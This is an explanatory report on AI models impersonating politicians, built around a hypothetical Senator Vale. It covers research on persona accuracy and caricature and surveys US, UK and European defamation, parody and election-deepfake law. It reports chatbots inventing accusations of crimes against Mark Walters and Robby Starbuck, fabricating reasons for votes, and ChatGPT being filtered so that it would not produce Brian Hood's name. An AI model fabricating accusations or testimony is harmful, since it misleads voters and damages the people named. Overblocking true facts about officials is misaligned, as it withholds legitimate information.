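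There is some evidence that models can identify politicians' positions. *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions* (2023) used ChatGPT to place US senators on a scale of support for gun control. Although the model's training data ended in September 2021, the scores helped predict which Republicans would vote for the gun law that Congress passed in June 2022, even after the researchers allowed for each senator's general ideology. This is only one vote, on a subject where senators have long public records. Vale may have a similar record on farm subsidies, but a model would have less evidence to use on a question about deep-sea mining.

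The European models had little information about many members. Given only a member's name, the smaller Llama mentioned the correct European group at least once for 150 of the 653 members who belonged to one. The problem is worse for a newly elected politician, because a persona based on her party and district leaves out whatever distinguishes her from her predecessor.

Politicians also change their minds, and they sometimes vote for reasons that have little to do with the bill. Members of the European Parliament may abstain to avoid choosing between their national party and their European group, each of which can affect their careers. The models faced no such pressure, which may partly explain why they missed most abstentions. If Vale's silence on the farm bill is tactical too, a model that predicts her vote from her beliefs could get the vote wrong even if it has her beliefs right.

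### Reasons for votes nobody cast

Kreutner and colleagues' models predicted votes more accurately when they wrote out their reasoning, but this reasoning could make a wrong prediction more convincing. The researchers warn that the models produced plausible arguments that used real details from a politician's life to defend a position the politician had not taken in the vote. They worry that people could use such arguments to spread false accounts of politicians' motives.

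Even when a model predicts a politician's vote correctly, its explanation of the vote may be wrong. In an example from Li, Gong and Jiang, a simulated Republican votes for a coin to mark the Marine Corps' 250th anniversary, as the real member did. The simulated member explains that many constituents "have served or have family members in the military" and that party leaders' endorsement reinforced the decision. Nobody asked the real member why, so this explanation is plausible but invented. In a first-person chat, it would read like the member's own testimony.

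Models are better at guessing the reasons for a legislative proposal when those reasons are routine. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, gave six models 15 Romanian legislative proposals and asked for the likely official justification of each. An AI judge scored the best three models above 4.6 out of 5 for closeness to the real justification. They did well on standard proposals, such as those that put European Union rules into effect, but made up plausible reasons for politically unusual ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to choose the right kinds of argument but support them with wrong dates or article numbers. Fifteen proposals is a small sample, but the pattern fits the voting studies, in which models did best on politicians who behaved as expected.

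### Speaking at length in character

A model that talks as Vale for half an hour can avoid every factual error and still misrepresent her, for example by mentioning crop insurance in each answer or sounding angrier than she ever has. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023), an early attempt to measure this, defines a caricature as a portrayal that is recognisable as its subject (individuation) and exaggerates what makes the subject recognisable.

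Their method starts with two sets of reference answers, one in which the model discusses a topic as an unspecified "person" and one in which it speaks as the persona with no topic, which tends to bring out stereotypes. The researchers then ask the persona about the topic and train a simple classifier to distinguish its answers from the unspecified person's. If the classifier cannot distinguish them, there is no caricature. Otherwise, the researchers build a scale between words typical of the persona and words typical of the topic, and measure where the answers fall on it. Let s be the average position of the persona's answers on the topic, d that of the unspecified person's and p that of the persona with no topic. The exaggeration score is (s − d) / (p − d). A score near 0 means the persona discussed the topic much as the unspecified person did, and a score near 1 means it talked mostly about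 itself.

For example, when GPT-4 was asked about computers and electronics while simulating a nonbinary person, it talked about identity. Caricature was especially likely in simulations of political and marginalised groups, and on general, uncontroversial topics. A broad topic gives the model little to say, so it fills the answer with the persona's traits. A simulated Vale might therefore be more of a caricature when talking about museums than about farm policy.

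Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, found that giving a model more of a person's own words helped in one way and did harm in another. They simulated 1,186 people who had posted on X about the 2024 US presidential election and had six models reply to the posts those people had answered. Some prompts gave only a score for the user's political leaning, while others gave the user's name, biography and 30 past posts.

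The longer prompts made the simulations more consistent. DeepSeek's replies as Republican users matched those users' politics about 45 per cent of the time with the short prompt and 95 per cent with the long one. But the longer prompts also made simulated neutral users more partisan, reducing their share of neutral replies from 71 to 13 per cent. Fewer than 4 per cent of the real posts contained a hashtag and about 13 per cent an emoji, while roughly half of Mistral's replies contained such markers. DeepSeek used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as real users did. Some models, notably Google's, were also more abusive than the people they imitated, especially when imitating users on the right.

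These figures are for social media users and may not hold for officeholders. A senator's record includes committee questions, letters and speeches about procedure, which might restrain a model that has otherwise seen only other people's angriest posts. The prompts also asked for replies of no more than 100 characters, a length that favours slogans. But politicians repeat their best lines on purpose, so a model that picks out whatever is most distinctive in Vale's speeches may find little beyond her stump speech.

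The finding is compatible with the *InterviewSim* result that past interviews made personas contradict the facts less often. The two studies measured different things, and a persona can get more facts right while becoming more of a caricature. When the models in Polistemics described parties in the third person, they tended to tone down the parties' language. The models and tasks were too different for a firm comparison, but an assistant may make Vale sound milder than she is when it summarizes her views and fiercer than she is when it plays her.

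Asking people whether an imitation seems real will not show whether it is accurate. Herbold and colleagues' raters preferred the imitations to the real answers, and Cheng and colleagues point out that people are more likely to believe stereotypes about groups they have little experience of. *Simulating The U.S. Senate* (2024), which modelled members of the Senate's intelligence committee, had experts score its simulation for believability. Experts are harder to fool than most voters, but they may still find a simulated senator believable because she says what they already expected.

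### Errors over a whole conversation

Most of these tests score one answer at a time, but people who talk to a persona ask several questions. If a hypothetical bot is right 95 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent of each other, the chance that ten answers are all correct is about 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰). If the bot is right 80 per cent of the time, the chance is about 11 per cent.

In practice, errors tend to cluster in certain conversations. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment on persuasive chatbots, rated the accuracy of 12,681 claims from 1,448 conversations on 60 issues. It counted 95.7 per cent of the claims as accurate, and in about 75 per cent of the conversations it counted every claim as accurate. The average conversation contained almost nine claims, so independent errors would have left roughly 68 per cent of conversations free of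 them. Variation in conversation length accounts for part of the difference. In 83 conversations, fewer than four-fifths of the claims were accurate. The bots were arguing about policies and did not speak as politicians, so the figures show how errors cluster but not how often a Vale bot would be wrong.

Role-play probably makes the bunching worse. Once a simulated Vale says she will vote for the farm bill, she has to explain why, defend the decision against objections and perhaps say what she will do if the bill fails. Each answer may follow sensibly from the one before, but they all depend on a decision the model made up. Anyone who checks such a bot should read whole conversations, because a random sample of single answers could include her reasons and miss the sentence announcing the decision.

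## What do parody and defamation law protect?

If an AI invents a vote or a quotation for Senator Vale, she might sue for defamation, the publication of a false statement that damages someone's reputation. In the United States she would probably lose, because the Supreme Court reads the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech as protecting many mistakes about public officials, and as protecting ridicule of them even more strongly. The leading cases are decades older than chatbots, but judges now have to apply them to cloned voices and to false statements that no person wrote.

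### Mistakes about officials

In 1960 *The New York Times* printed an advertisement seeking donations for the legal defence of Martin Luther King Jr. It contained some small errors, such as the claim that police in Montgomery, Alabama, had arrested King seven times, when they had arrested him four times. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of the police, sued for libel although the advertisement did not name him, and a jury awarded him $500,000.

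The Supreme Court threw out the award in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). It reasoned that free debate inevitably produces mistakes, and that critics who had to guarantee every fact would keep quiet even when they were right. A public official must therefore prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The test has nothing to do with spite, so a blogger who detests Vale but believes his own story has not acted with actual malice.

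Later decisions extended the rule to other public figures. They also held that recklessness means having serious doubts about a statement's truth, so failing to check it is not enough. The evidence has to be clear and convincing, a higher standard than the usual civil one of "more likely than not". A private citizen can generally win by proving negligence.

### Jokes that nobody takes as fact

*Hustler* magazine ran a mock advertisement for Campari in 1983. In the real advertisements, celebrities recalled their "first time" drinking it. In the parody, Jerry Falwell, a Baptist minister and conservative campaigner, describes a drunken encounter with his mother in an outhouse. Small print at the bottom told readers not to take it seriously. A jury rejected Falwell's libel claim because nobody could reasonably understand the piece as describing real events, but awarded him $200,000 for emotional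 distress.

In *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988) the Supreme Court unanimously overturned that award too. It held that public figures who sue over emotional distress caused by a publication must meet the *Sullivan* standard by showing a false statement of fact made with actual malice. Falwell's lawyers had argued that the advertisement was too outrageous to deserve protection. The Court replied that political cartoonists had always been cruel, and that an outrageousness test would let jurors punish whatever they found distasteful. The advertisement was an invented first-person interview with a living man, so the courts have already dealt with role-play mocking a public figure.

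*Hustler* had labeled its parody, and *Novak v. City of Parma* raised the question of whether a parodist must. In 2016 Anthony Novak made a Facebook page that looked like that of the police department in Parma, Ohio. One post was a recruitment notice that strongly encouraged minorities not to apply. Police arrested Novak, and he spent four days in jail. A jury later acquitted him of disrupting police operations, and he then sued the city and its officers.

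When Novak asked the Supreme Court to hear his case in 2022, the satirical newspaper *The Onion* filed a brief in his support. It argued that parody works by imitating a serious form closely enough to fool readers briefly, then letting them realise their mistake. *The Onion* demonstrated this in the brief by claiming to have 4.3 trillion daily readers. It also argued that a label at the top would spoil the effect and that a reasonable reader does not need one.

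The federal appeals court had already accepted much of this argument in 2019, when it wrote that protection for parody does not depend on everyone getting the joke. But Novak still lost in 2022, when the same court decided that the officers were immune from his suit, partly because he had deleted comments warning that the page was fake and had copied the department's genuine warning about it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The brief's argument also depends on something in the parody revealing that it is one. A cloned voice makes the imitation much easier, and the person using it can leave out the absurd part.

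### Why a politician's likeness is hard to protect

Many American states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name, voice or face. If a tractor company cloned Vale's voice to endorse its products, she would have a good claim. But courts and legislatures have kept the right from covering political speech. California's statute, for instance, requires no consent for uses in news, public affairs or a political campaign.

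The law can protect even an advertisement if its joke is political. In 1997 *New York* magazine ran advertisements on city buses that called the magazine possibly the only good thing in New York that Mayor Rudy Giuliani hadn't taken credit for. The transit authority took them down after the mayor's office complained that they used his name without permission, but a federal appeals court sided with the magazine.

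A company that charged for conversations with an imitation senator would be a harder case. Biographies and satirical films also make money, and politicians can't demand a fee for them. California's courts ask whether a work adds enough of its own expression or mainly sells a likeness. A persona that only reproduces Vale would be more vulnerable under that test than one that mocks her.

### The false Kamala Harris

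On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes videos under the name "Mr Reagan", posted a fake campaign advertisement for Vice President Kamala Harris. It used an AI imitation of her voice to make her appear to call herself "the ultimate diversity hire" and say that anyone who criticised her was sexist and racist. Kohls had labelled the video as parody, but Elon Musk reposted it without saying so. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, denounced it and on 17 September signed two bills on election deepfakes. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. X and the satirical website The Babylon Bee later sued too.

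One of the laws, AB 2839, applied to the people who made and shared realistic fake audio or video of a candidate doing or saying something they had not, if it was reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. Parody was lawful only if it carried a notice that it had been manipulated "for purposes of satire or parody". Anyone who received unlawful content could sue.

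Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down the law on 29 August 2025. He found in *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025) that it discriminated by viewpoint because it punished fakes that harmed a candidate but not ones that flattered a candidate. The law therefore had to pass strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show that a law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest, citing the robocalls that imitated Joe Biden's voice and told New Hampshire voters to stay away from the polls. But he thought the state had resorted to censorship before trying fact-checking, public education or narrower rules, such as a ban on lies about when and where to vote.

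The labelling rule failed as well. The notice would have filled the screen in many videos, and Mendez wrote that "a mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire would kill the joke". He also found the law too vague. A deepfake of a candidate calling for open borders might repel some voters and attract others, so nobody could be sure whether it hurt her chances. California's own lawyer would not say at the hearing whether the law covered Kohls's video.

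The case against forcing a comedian to ruin his own joke is strong. Mendez was less convincing about the alternatives. He accepted evidence that X's crowd-written Community Notes and its chatbot, Grok, were already flagging misinformation at scale. But Demos's Scottish test, which included Grok, found many errors, and the warnings in Clark and Lewandowsky's study did not fully remove a deepfake's influence. Mendez also noted that politicians could already sue for defamation, but a false quotation can lose a candidate votes without being defamatory.

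The companion law, AB 2655, required platforms with at least a million users in California to remove certain election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report and to label others. Mendez had rejected it from the bench on 5 August, on different grounds. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law of 1996, says that nobody may treat an online service or its users as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Deciding what to remove or label is a publisher's role, so Mendez held that Section 230 overrode AB 2655. He said that "no parts of AB 2655 can be salvaged," according to the Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025).

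California appealed that ruling. Its lawyers argue that AB 2655 does not treat platforms as publishers, because it leaves them no editorial choice about reported deepfakes and only makes them obey the law. In *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp*, Kurtzberg, Abrams and colleagues (2026) reply for X that every statute imposes a duty to obey the law, so California's reading would leave Section 230 with little effect. They add that platforms would still have to judge each report, in a year with at least 866 candidates. X's argument seems stronger.

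X filed that brief in March 2026, while the appeal was before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. A win for California would leave open whether AB 2655 also violates the First Amendment, because Mendez never decided that question. According to the brief, the appeal concerns only AB 2655, so the August ruling against AB 2839 remains in place. But that injunction protects only Kohls, The Babylon Bee and the third plaintiff, Kelly Chang Rickert, so another satirist would have to rely on Mendez's reasoning.

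### Minnesota's law survives, for now

Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator, also challenged a 2023 Minnesota law that bans deepfakes meant to influence elections. In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino refused to suspend it. She held that Kohls lacked standing (the right to bring the case) because no reasonable person would take his labelled parodies for the real Harris, so the law did not threaten him. Kohls did better in California, where his parodies were at greater legal risk and Mendez thought that ordinary people had taken such videos for real.

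The court refused Franson's request to suspend the law because she had waited 16 months after it passed to ask. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the Eighth Circuit, the appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, upheld that refusal on 9 February 2026. The ruling let the state keep enforcing the law while the case continued, but did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

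X has fared no better in Minnesota. Provinzino paused its constitutional claims until the Eighth Circuit ruled in Kohls's case, but let X argue in the meantime that Section 230 overrode the law, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). In December 2025 she rejected that argument, again for lack of standing. The law punishes people who spread deepfakes intending to hurt a candidate or sway an election, and X had described itself as indifferent to why its users post them. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* quotes her as saying that X's lawyer "admitted as much at oral argument". The Eighth Circuit's February ruling removed the reason for pausing X's constitutional claims.

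### A false accusation from ChatGPT

Kohls chose every word that his fake Harris spoke, but when a model invents an accusation, there may be nobody who chose it. *Walters v. OpenAI*, which Judge Tracie Cason decided in Georgia in May 2025, was the first such case that an American court examined in detail.

Mark Walters hosts radio programmes about gun rights. In 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against the attorney general of Washington state. ChatGPT correctly summarised the passages that Riehl pasted in. When he gave it a link instead, it responded that it could not open web pages. He kept trying, and it eventually produced a summary in which Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, worked out within 90 minutes that this was false.

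Cason found that ChatGPT's answer was not defamatory, according to the law firm Loeb's summary, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025). The test in Georgia is whether a reader could reasonably understand a statement as describing actual facts, and the jury had considered a similar question about the outhouse claim in Falwell's case. A reader in Riehl's position could not have understood the answer that way, because ChatGPT had told him that it couldn't read the document and OpenAI had repeatedly warned users about errors. Riehl also admitted that he had not believed the answer.

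Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent in releasing a product it knew would make things up. Cason rejected this argument because it would make the company liable for every error, however careful it was. OpenAI's expert had testified that it led the industry in reducing mistakes, and Walters offered no contrary evidence. As a public figure, he also had to prove actual malice, a stricter standard that he could not meet without proving negligence. He conceded that the answer had not harmed him, and he could not recover punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction, as Georgia requires.

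Eric Goldman, a law professor, thinks the case was too weak to settle much. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, he also warns that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim, nobody will ever win one of these suits. He adds that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard that courts will judge it by. But Cason relied heavily on what Riehl knew. A voter who asks about an unfamiliar candidate has no board papers to compare with the answer, and has more reason to believe a current assistant that searches the web and cites sources. AEI (2025) sees a benefit in the ruling because it encourages companies to warn users and reduce errors. It also notes that a person libelled by a chatbot would have a better chance of winning against a newspaper that repeated the claim.

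### Robby Starbuck against Meta and Google

Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Meta in 2025 over its AI's statements that he took part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Meta settled that August and hired him to advise on political bias in its chatbot, according to *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*. The settlement produced no ruling that others could rely on.

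In October he sued Google over 22 statements from its AI products. They included claims that he had sexually assaulted a minor, stalked an ex-wife who does not exist and shot a man in the leg. Google did not argue that any of the statements was true. It asked the Delaware Superior Court to dismiss the case before discovery, when each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses.

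On 24 July 2026, the court refused to dismiss Starbuck's case against Google. Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, explains that a Delaware judge at this stage assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether he could possibly win. That standard defeated most of Google's arguments. For example, Google pointed to its disclaimers, but nothing before the court showed their wording or who had seen them. Starbuck also did not have to prove that any reader believed the statements, because Delaware law, unlike Cason's analysis in Georgia, does not require it.

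Starbuck's best evidence of actual malice may be that he complained in writing to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. Judge Meghan Adams thought it possible that the letters had identified the same falsehoods and reached people who could have stopped them. Walters had made no such complaint to OpenAI.

Starbuck alleges that Google's AI itself admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked, and to having given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe an AI he called a habitual liar. Adams would not rule out that the admissions were accurate. At trial they should count for little unless Google's records support them, because a model that can generate a false criminal conviction can just as easily generate a false confession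 or user count.

Neither Starbuck nor Google has won yet. Walters also got past a motion to dismiss, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward* reports, but lost after both sides had presented evidence. Starbuck will have to find the people who read the false statements, which his lawyer conceded could be difficult, and show what particular Google employees knew.

### Who spoke, and who knew?

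A chatbot is not a legal person, so it cannot be sued. The plausible defendants are the company that made the model, the operator who built a persona with it and the user who published the result. The Delaware ruling does not decide which of them is liable. Google accepted, for the purposes of its motion, that an AI's output can be defamatory, and Claims Journal (2026) observes that Adams "punted on first-of-their-kind issues".

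Google also did not rely on Section 230 in that motion. The section protects a service from liability for what "another information content provider" supplied, and anyone who helps to create or develop the information counts as a provider. A search engine that displays a newspaper's false sentence about Vale is repeating someone else's words, whereas a model that composes a new accusation seems to be creating its own, even if it learned to write from other people's text. A company would have a better argument if the user had dictated the falsehood and asked the model only to fix the grammar. In *Bouck*, a recent case about advertising on social media, the court let claims proceed on a similar theory, that a platform's generative AI tools could make it a "creator" of unlawful content, according to Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026). The decision is preliminary and does not bind other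 courts.

Section 230 offers more protection once the text is posted outside the chat. It shields platforms that carry a user's post and people who share what somebody else wrote. If Vale's opponent generates a false confession and ten thousand supporters repost it, Vale can sue the opponent but probably not the supporters or the platform.

The actual malice test is hard to apply to a model because it depends on what a speaker knew or doubted, and courts have no way to determine that for software. When the speaker is an organisation, courts look for a responsible person in it who knew the statement was false or doubted it. At a newspaper, a reporter and an editor read the story before it is published, but usually nobody at an AI company reads an answer before the user does. When Google's model Gemma invented an accusation against Marsha Blackburn, Blackburn could easily have shown that it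 was false and damaging, but she would have struggled to name anyone at Google who knew about it beforehand.

Starbuck tries to give the company knowledge of the falsehood by complaining. This makes sense for a specific, recurring falsehood, but a model can phrase an accusation in many ways, and a letter about an invented assault does not obviously put the company on notice of an invented shooting. A company can also overcorrect. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT had described him as guilty in a bribery scandal in which he was the whistleblower. A filter later stopped ChatGPT from producing his name at all, which also blocked true statements about an elected official.

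Vale could also argue that the reckless act was the design of the product. Cason rejected a version of this argument when she refused to find negligence in the mere release of a fallible model. The argument would be stronger against an operator who told a persona to answer every question about Vale confidently and never admit that it didn't know something. That operator would have good reason to expect false statements, though a court might still want proof that he doubted the particular statement Vale sued over.

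### Britain and Europe

A politician has a better chance of winning a defamation case in England than in America. She does not have to prove actual malice, and the defendant usually has to prove that the statement was true. Since the Defamation Act 2013 she must show that the statement caused or was likely to cause serious harm to her reputation, which excludes trivial claims. A publisher can defend a false statement by showing that it reasonably believed publication was in the public interest. An AI company might find that defence hard to use, because nobody there had read the answer or formed any belief about it. The lack of human intent, which helps the company in America, may therefore hurt it in England. The company could still argue that it was not legally the statement's author or publisher.

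Labels can protect an English publisher if ordinary readers would read and understand them. In *Charleston v. News Group Newspapers* (1995), two actors from the soap opera *Neighbours* sued a newspaper that had printed their faces on the bodies of pornographic models. The accompanying article explained that the pictures came from a computer game that used the actors' faces without permission. The House of Lords rejected the claim because an ordinary reader would read the article as well as look at the pictures. That reasoning would not cover someone who shared the pictures without the article.

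In 1998, Alan Clark, a Conservative MP and well-known diarist, successfully sued the *Evening Standard* for passing off (trading on someone else's reputation) and false attribution of authorship. The newspaper had run a spoof of his diary under his name and photograph. An introductory note named the real writer, but the judge found that many readers would skim past it. Clark did not need to show that the entries defamed him. An American court would probably have protected the column. Vale could not simply copy Clark's claim, however, because it depended partly on Clark's market as a writer.

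The European Union has no common law of defamation, and its members weigh free speech against reputation differently. The European Convention on Human Rights, which also binds Britain, protects satire and allows more criticism of politicians than of private people, but national courts can weigh that protection against a person's dignity and reputation. In 2017 a court in Hamburg barred the comedian Jan Böhmermann from repeating most of an obscene poem about Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the president of Turkey. Erdoğan would have lost under *Falwell*, because no reasonable listener would have taken the lines as fact.

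In September 2025 a Hamburg court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI over its chatbot Grok's false claim that Campact, a German campaign group, received taxpayers' money. An order to stop repeating a falsehood can help a candidate more than damages awarded two years after the election. European data protection law also requires companies to keep personal data accurate and lets people ask for corrections, whether or not anyone acted with malice.

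### The cows and the quotation

If a user asks an assistant for the sketch in which Vale consults the cows about the farm bill, and posts it without a label, American law clearly protects it. No reasonable reader would believe the events in the sketch happened, so Vale has no claim for libel or emotional distress, and her likeness rights do not cover political comedy.

The sketch could be much less silly and still be safe from a defamation claim. In 1999 the *Dallas Observer* ran a satirical story, not labelled as satire, in which a real judge and a real district attorney in Texas defended jailing a six-year-old over a book report. The newspaper invented quotations for both, and some readers believed the story. The Texas Supreme Court ruled for the newspaper in 2004 because a reasonable reader would have noticed the absurdities. But if the cows thanked Vale for taking a specific bribe from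 a real dairy company, a reader might recognise the cows as a joke and still believe that Vale took the bribe.

The realistic quotation, in which Vale tells reporters that she can't support a bill that punishes farmers, has no such protection. If a user invented and posted it, Vale could prove actual malice quite easily, because the user knew she had not said it. She would have difficulty showing damage to her reputation, since opposing a farm bill is respectable for a senator.

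In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the Supreme Court recognised that a false quotation can injure someone by attributing to them an attitude they do not hold, but held that changing a speaker's words counts as knowing falsehood only if it materially changes the meaning. Vale could argue that the quotation makes her look like a hypocrite who has abandoned her own vote for a cap, though a judge might well think that too slight. She would have a strong case if the quotation had her confess to selling her vote, and almost none if it matched her record.

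Vale's position would be even weaker if the assistant had produced the quotation unprompted for a voter, because probably nobody at the company would have known about it until she complained. She would have the same problem if the assistant announced how she will vote while role-playing as her, and the further difficulty that the user had asked for a performance. Defamation law protects her reputation but gives her very little control over what positions other people say she holds.

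A company that makes an assistant must therefore decide much of this for itself. The First Amendment restrains governments, so a private company may refuse to write the cow sketch even though no American state could ban it. It may also label parody in a way that Mendez would not let California require. And it may decline to invent the sentence about punishing farmers, which could mislead thousands of voters before Vale had a claim that a court would hear.

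## Which laws restrict impersonating candidates and officials?

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters there got a phone call from a voice that sounded like Joe Biden's. The voice complained that Republicans were trying to draw Democrats into their own primary and called this "a bunch of malarkey". It asked listeners to save their votes for the general election, because "your vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday". Anyone who voted in the primary could still vote in November. Defamation law was of little use, since the call did no obvious harm to Biden's reputation and its main victims were the voters who answered. Regulators, prosecutors and voters tried other laws, with mixed results.

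### The cloned Biden

Steve Kramer, a political consultant working for Dean Phillips's presidential campaign, had arranged the calls. The campaign said it had known nothing about them. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer wrote the script himself and included "malarkey" because it was Biden's catchphrase. An acquaintance cloned Biden's voice for $150, and by the next evening a telemarketing company had placed 9,581 calls. Kramer also had the calls display the phone number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who was running a write-in campaign for Biden.

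The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone calls, responded on 8 February by ruling that the limits on calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" in the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 also cover voices made with AI. JD Supra points out that the ruling only applies the existing restrictions to AI voices, although the FCC's press release announced that it made them illegal in robocalls. The most important restriction is that a caller generally needs a person's consent before ringing their mobile phone with such a voice. This applies even if the call is not deceptive, so Biden would have needed voters' consent to send them a truthful message in a clone of his own voice. A campaign that used an openly artificial caller like Ashley today would probably need consent too.

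The FCC then fined Kramer $6 million for falsifying the caller ID, not for the voice, according to the law firm Cooley (2024). Federal law forbids callers to falsify caller ID with intent to defraud or cause harm, regardless of what they say on the call.

New Hampshire charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate, and a jury acquitted him on all counts in June 2025. Ramer (2025) reports the defence's arguments in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*. Kramer's lawyers argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the primary, which the national party had not sanctioned, was a meaningless straw poll. They also argued that he had not impersonated a candidate, because the message never gave Biden's name and Biden, who won as a write-in, had not put himself on the ballot. Kramer testified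 that he had wanted to warn the country about AI and called it "my one good deed this year". Jurors do not give reasons, so nobody can be sure which of these arguments persuaded them.

Kramer told the Associated Press that he would not pay the FCC's fine. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, settled with the agency for $1 million. In a separate civil case, the League of Women Voters and three voters won a judgment that Kramer had violated the Voting Rights Act, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act and two state laws. The court awarded the voters damages and barred him from sending deceptive AI robocalls nationwide. The League called the judgment a critical precedent, but that overstates its weight because Kramer never appeared in court to contest the case.

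### Posing as a campaign or a federal officer

The US Federal Election Campaign Act has long banned "fraudulent misrepresentation" in two situations, which the Federal Election Commission's *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024) sets out. A federal candidate or their agent may not pretend to be "speaking or writing or otherwise acting" for another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party. The law also bars anyone from pretending to act for a candidate or party to raise money.

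In July 2023 the advocacy group Public Citizen asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC) to make a rule applying this ban to deceptive AI content. After 14 months and more than 2,000 comments, the FEC declined and instead issued an interpretation that describes the law as "technology neutral" and treats an AI fake like a forged signature. The interpretation does not bind the FEC or anyone else. It confirms that fraud committed with AI is still fraud, which few people doubted, but does not settle the harder question of whom the ban covers. The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* (2024) notes that even supporters of a new rule accepted that the part about damaging a rival covers only candidates and their agents. The ban therefore does not apply to political action committees and private citizens unless they ask for money.

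The ban would have done little about the imitations that campaigns and their allies have made so far. Neither We Deserve Better, the super PAC behind Dean.Bot, nor the National Republican Senatorial Committee is a candidate, and We Deserve Better was trying to help Phillips. Bentley Hensel was a candidate when he built DonBot to speak as Don Beyer, so the ban could have applied to him, but he told everyone what he was doing and there was no fraud. The ban probably doesn't cover an attack advertisement that names its real sponsor, even if it puts invented words in an opponent's mouth, because the FEC's test is whether the sponsor pretends to act on the opponent's behalf.

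The FEC also reads "damaging" narrowly. Its *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024), the notice that turned down Public Citizen's request, applies the word only to communications intended to suppress votes for the misrepresented candidate. In July 2026 Senator Adam Schiff and Representative Ro Khanna, both California Democrats, reintroduced the AI Ads Act, which would ban fraudulent misrepresentation of candidates through AI content. The bill would also drop the damage requirement, according to IANS's *Bill Targets Fraudulent AI Political Ads* (2026).

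People who already hold federal office have further protection under a criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 912. Anyone who pretends to be a federal officer or employee, and then acts as one or uses the pretence to obtain something of value, faces up to three years in prison. The statute covers members of Congress, and in *Lamar v. United States* (1916) the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had posed as a congressman in dealings with Wall Street. It also fits the 2025 case in which an impostor messaged foreign ministers as Marco Rubio, though a prosecution would require finding the impostor. A user who asks an assistant to play Senator Vale falls outside the statute because nobody in that conversation is being deceived. The statute would not have protected James Talarico, because he was a state legislator running for the Senate and not yet a federal officer.

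### The bill in the Senate

The U.S. Senate's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2025), S. 1213, would fill some of these gaps. It would bar any person or group, not just candidates, from knowingly distributing "materially deceptive" AI-generated media about a federal candidate to influence an election or raise funds. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the bill in March 2025 with Josh Hawley, a Republican, and three other senators.

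A fake would be deceptive if a reasonable person, considering both the fake and the channel where it appears, would either believe that the candidate really said or did what it shows, or get a "fundamentally different" impression from the one the unaltered original would have given. The second condition could cover a video like the Schumer advertisement, which added a grin to a real quotation. The bill does not specify what "materially" adds to "deceptive", so courts would have to decide.

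A label would not automatically make a fake lawful, though it could keep a reasonable person from being deceived. Satire and parody would be exempt even without a label, which avoids the labelling requirement that Judge Mendez thought would ruin the joke. News organisations could show a fake if they made clear that it was fake or that its authenticity was in doubt. Candidates could ask a court to stop distribution and award damages, but would have to prove their case by clear and convincing evidence. The court could also order the losing side to pay the winner's legal fees, which might deter a poorly funded candidate from suing.

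The Senate has not acted on the bill since sending it to the Committee on Rules and Administration on the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2025) records no amendments or later steps. OpenAI endorsed the bill in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), which the company updated two weeks before the midterms and which still describes what the bill "would" do. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

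### Bans and labels in the states

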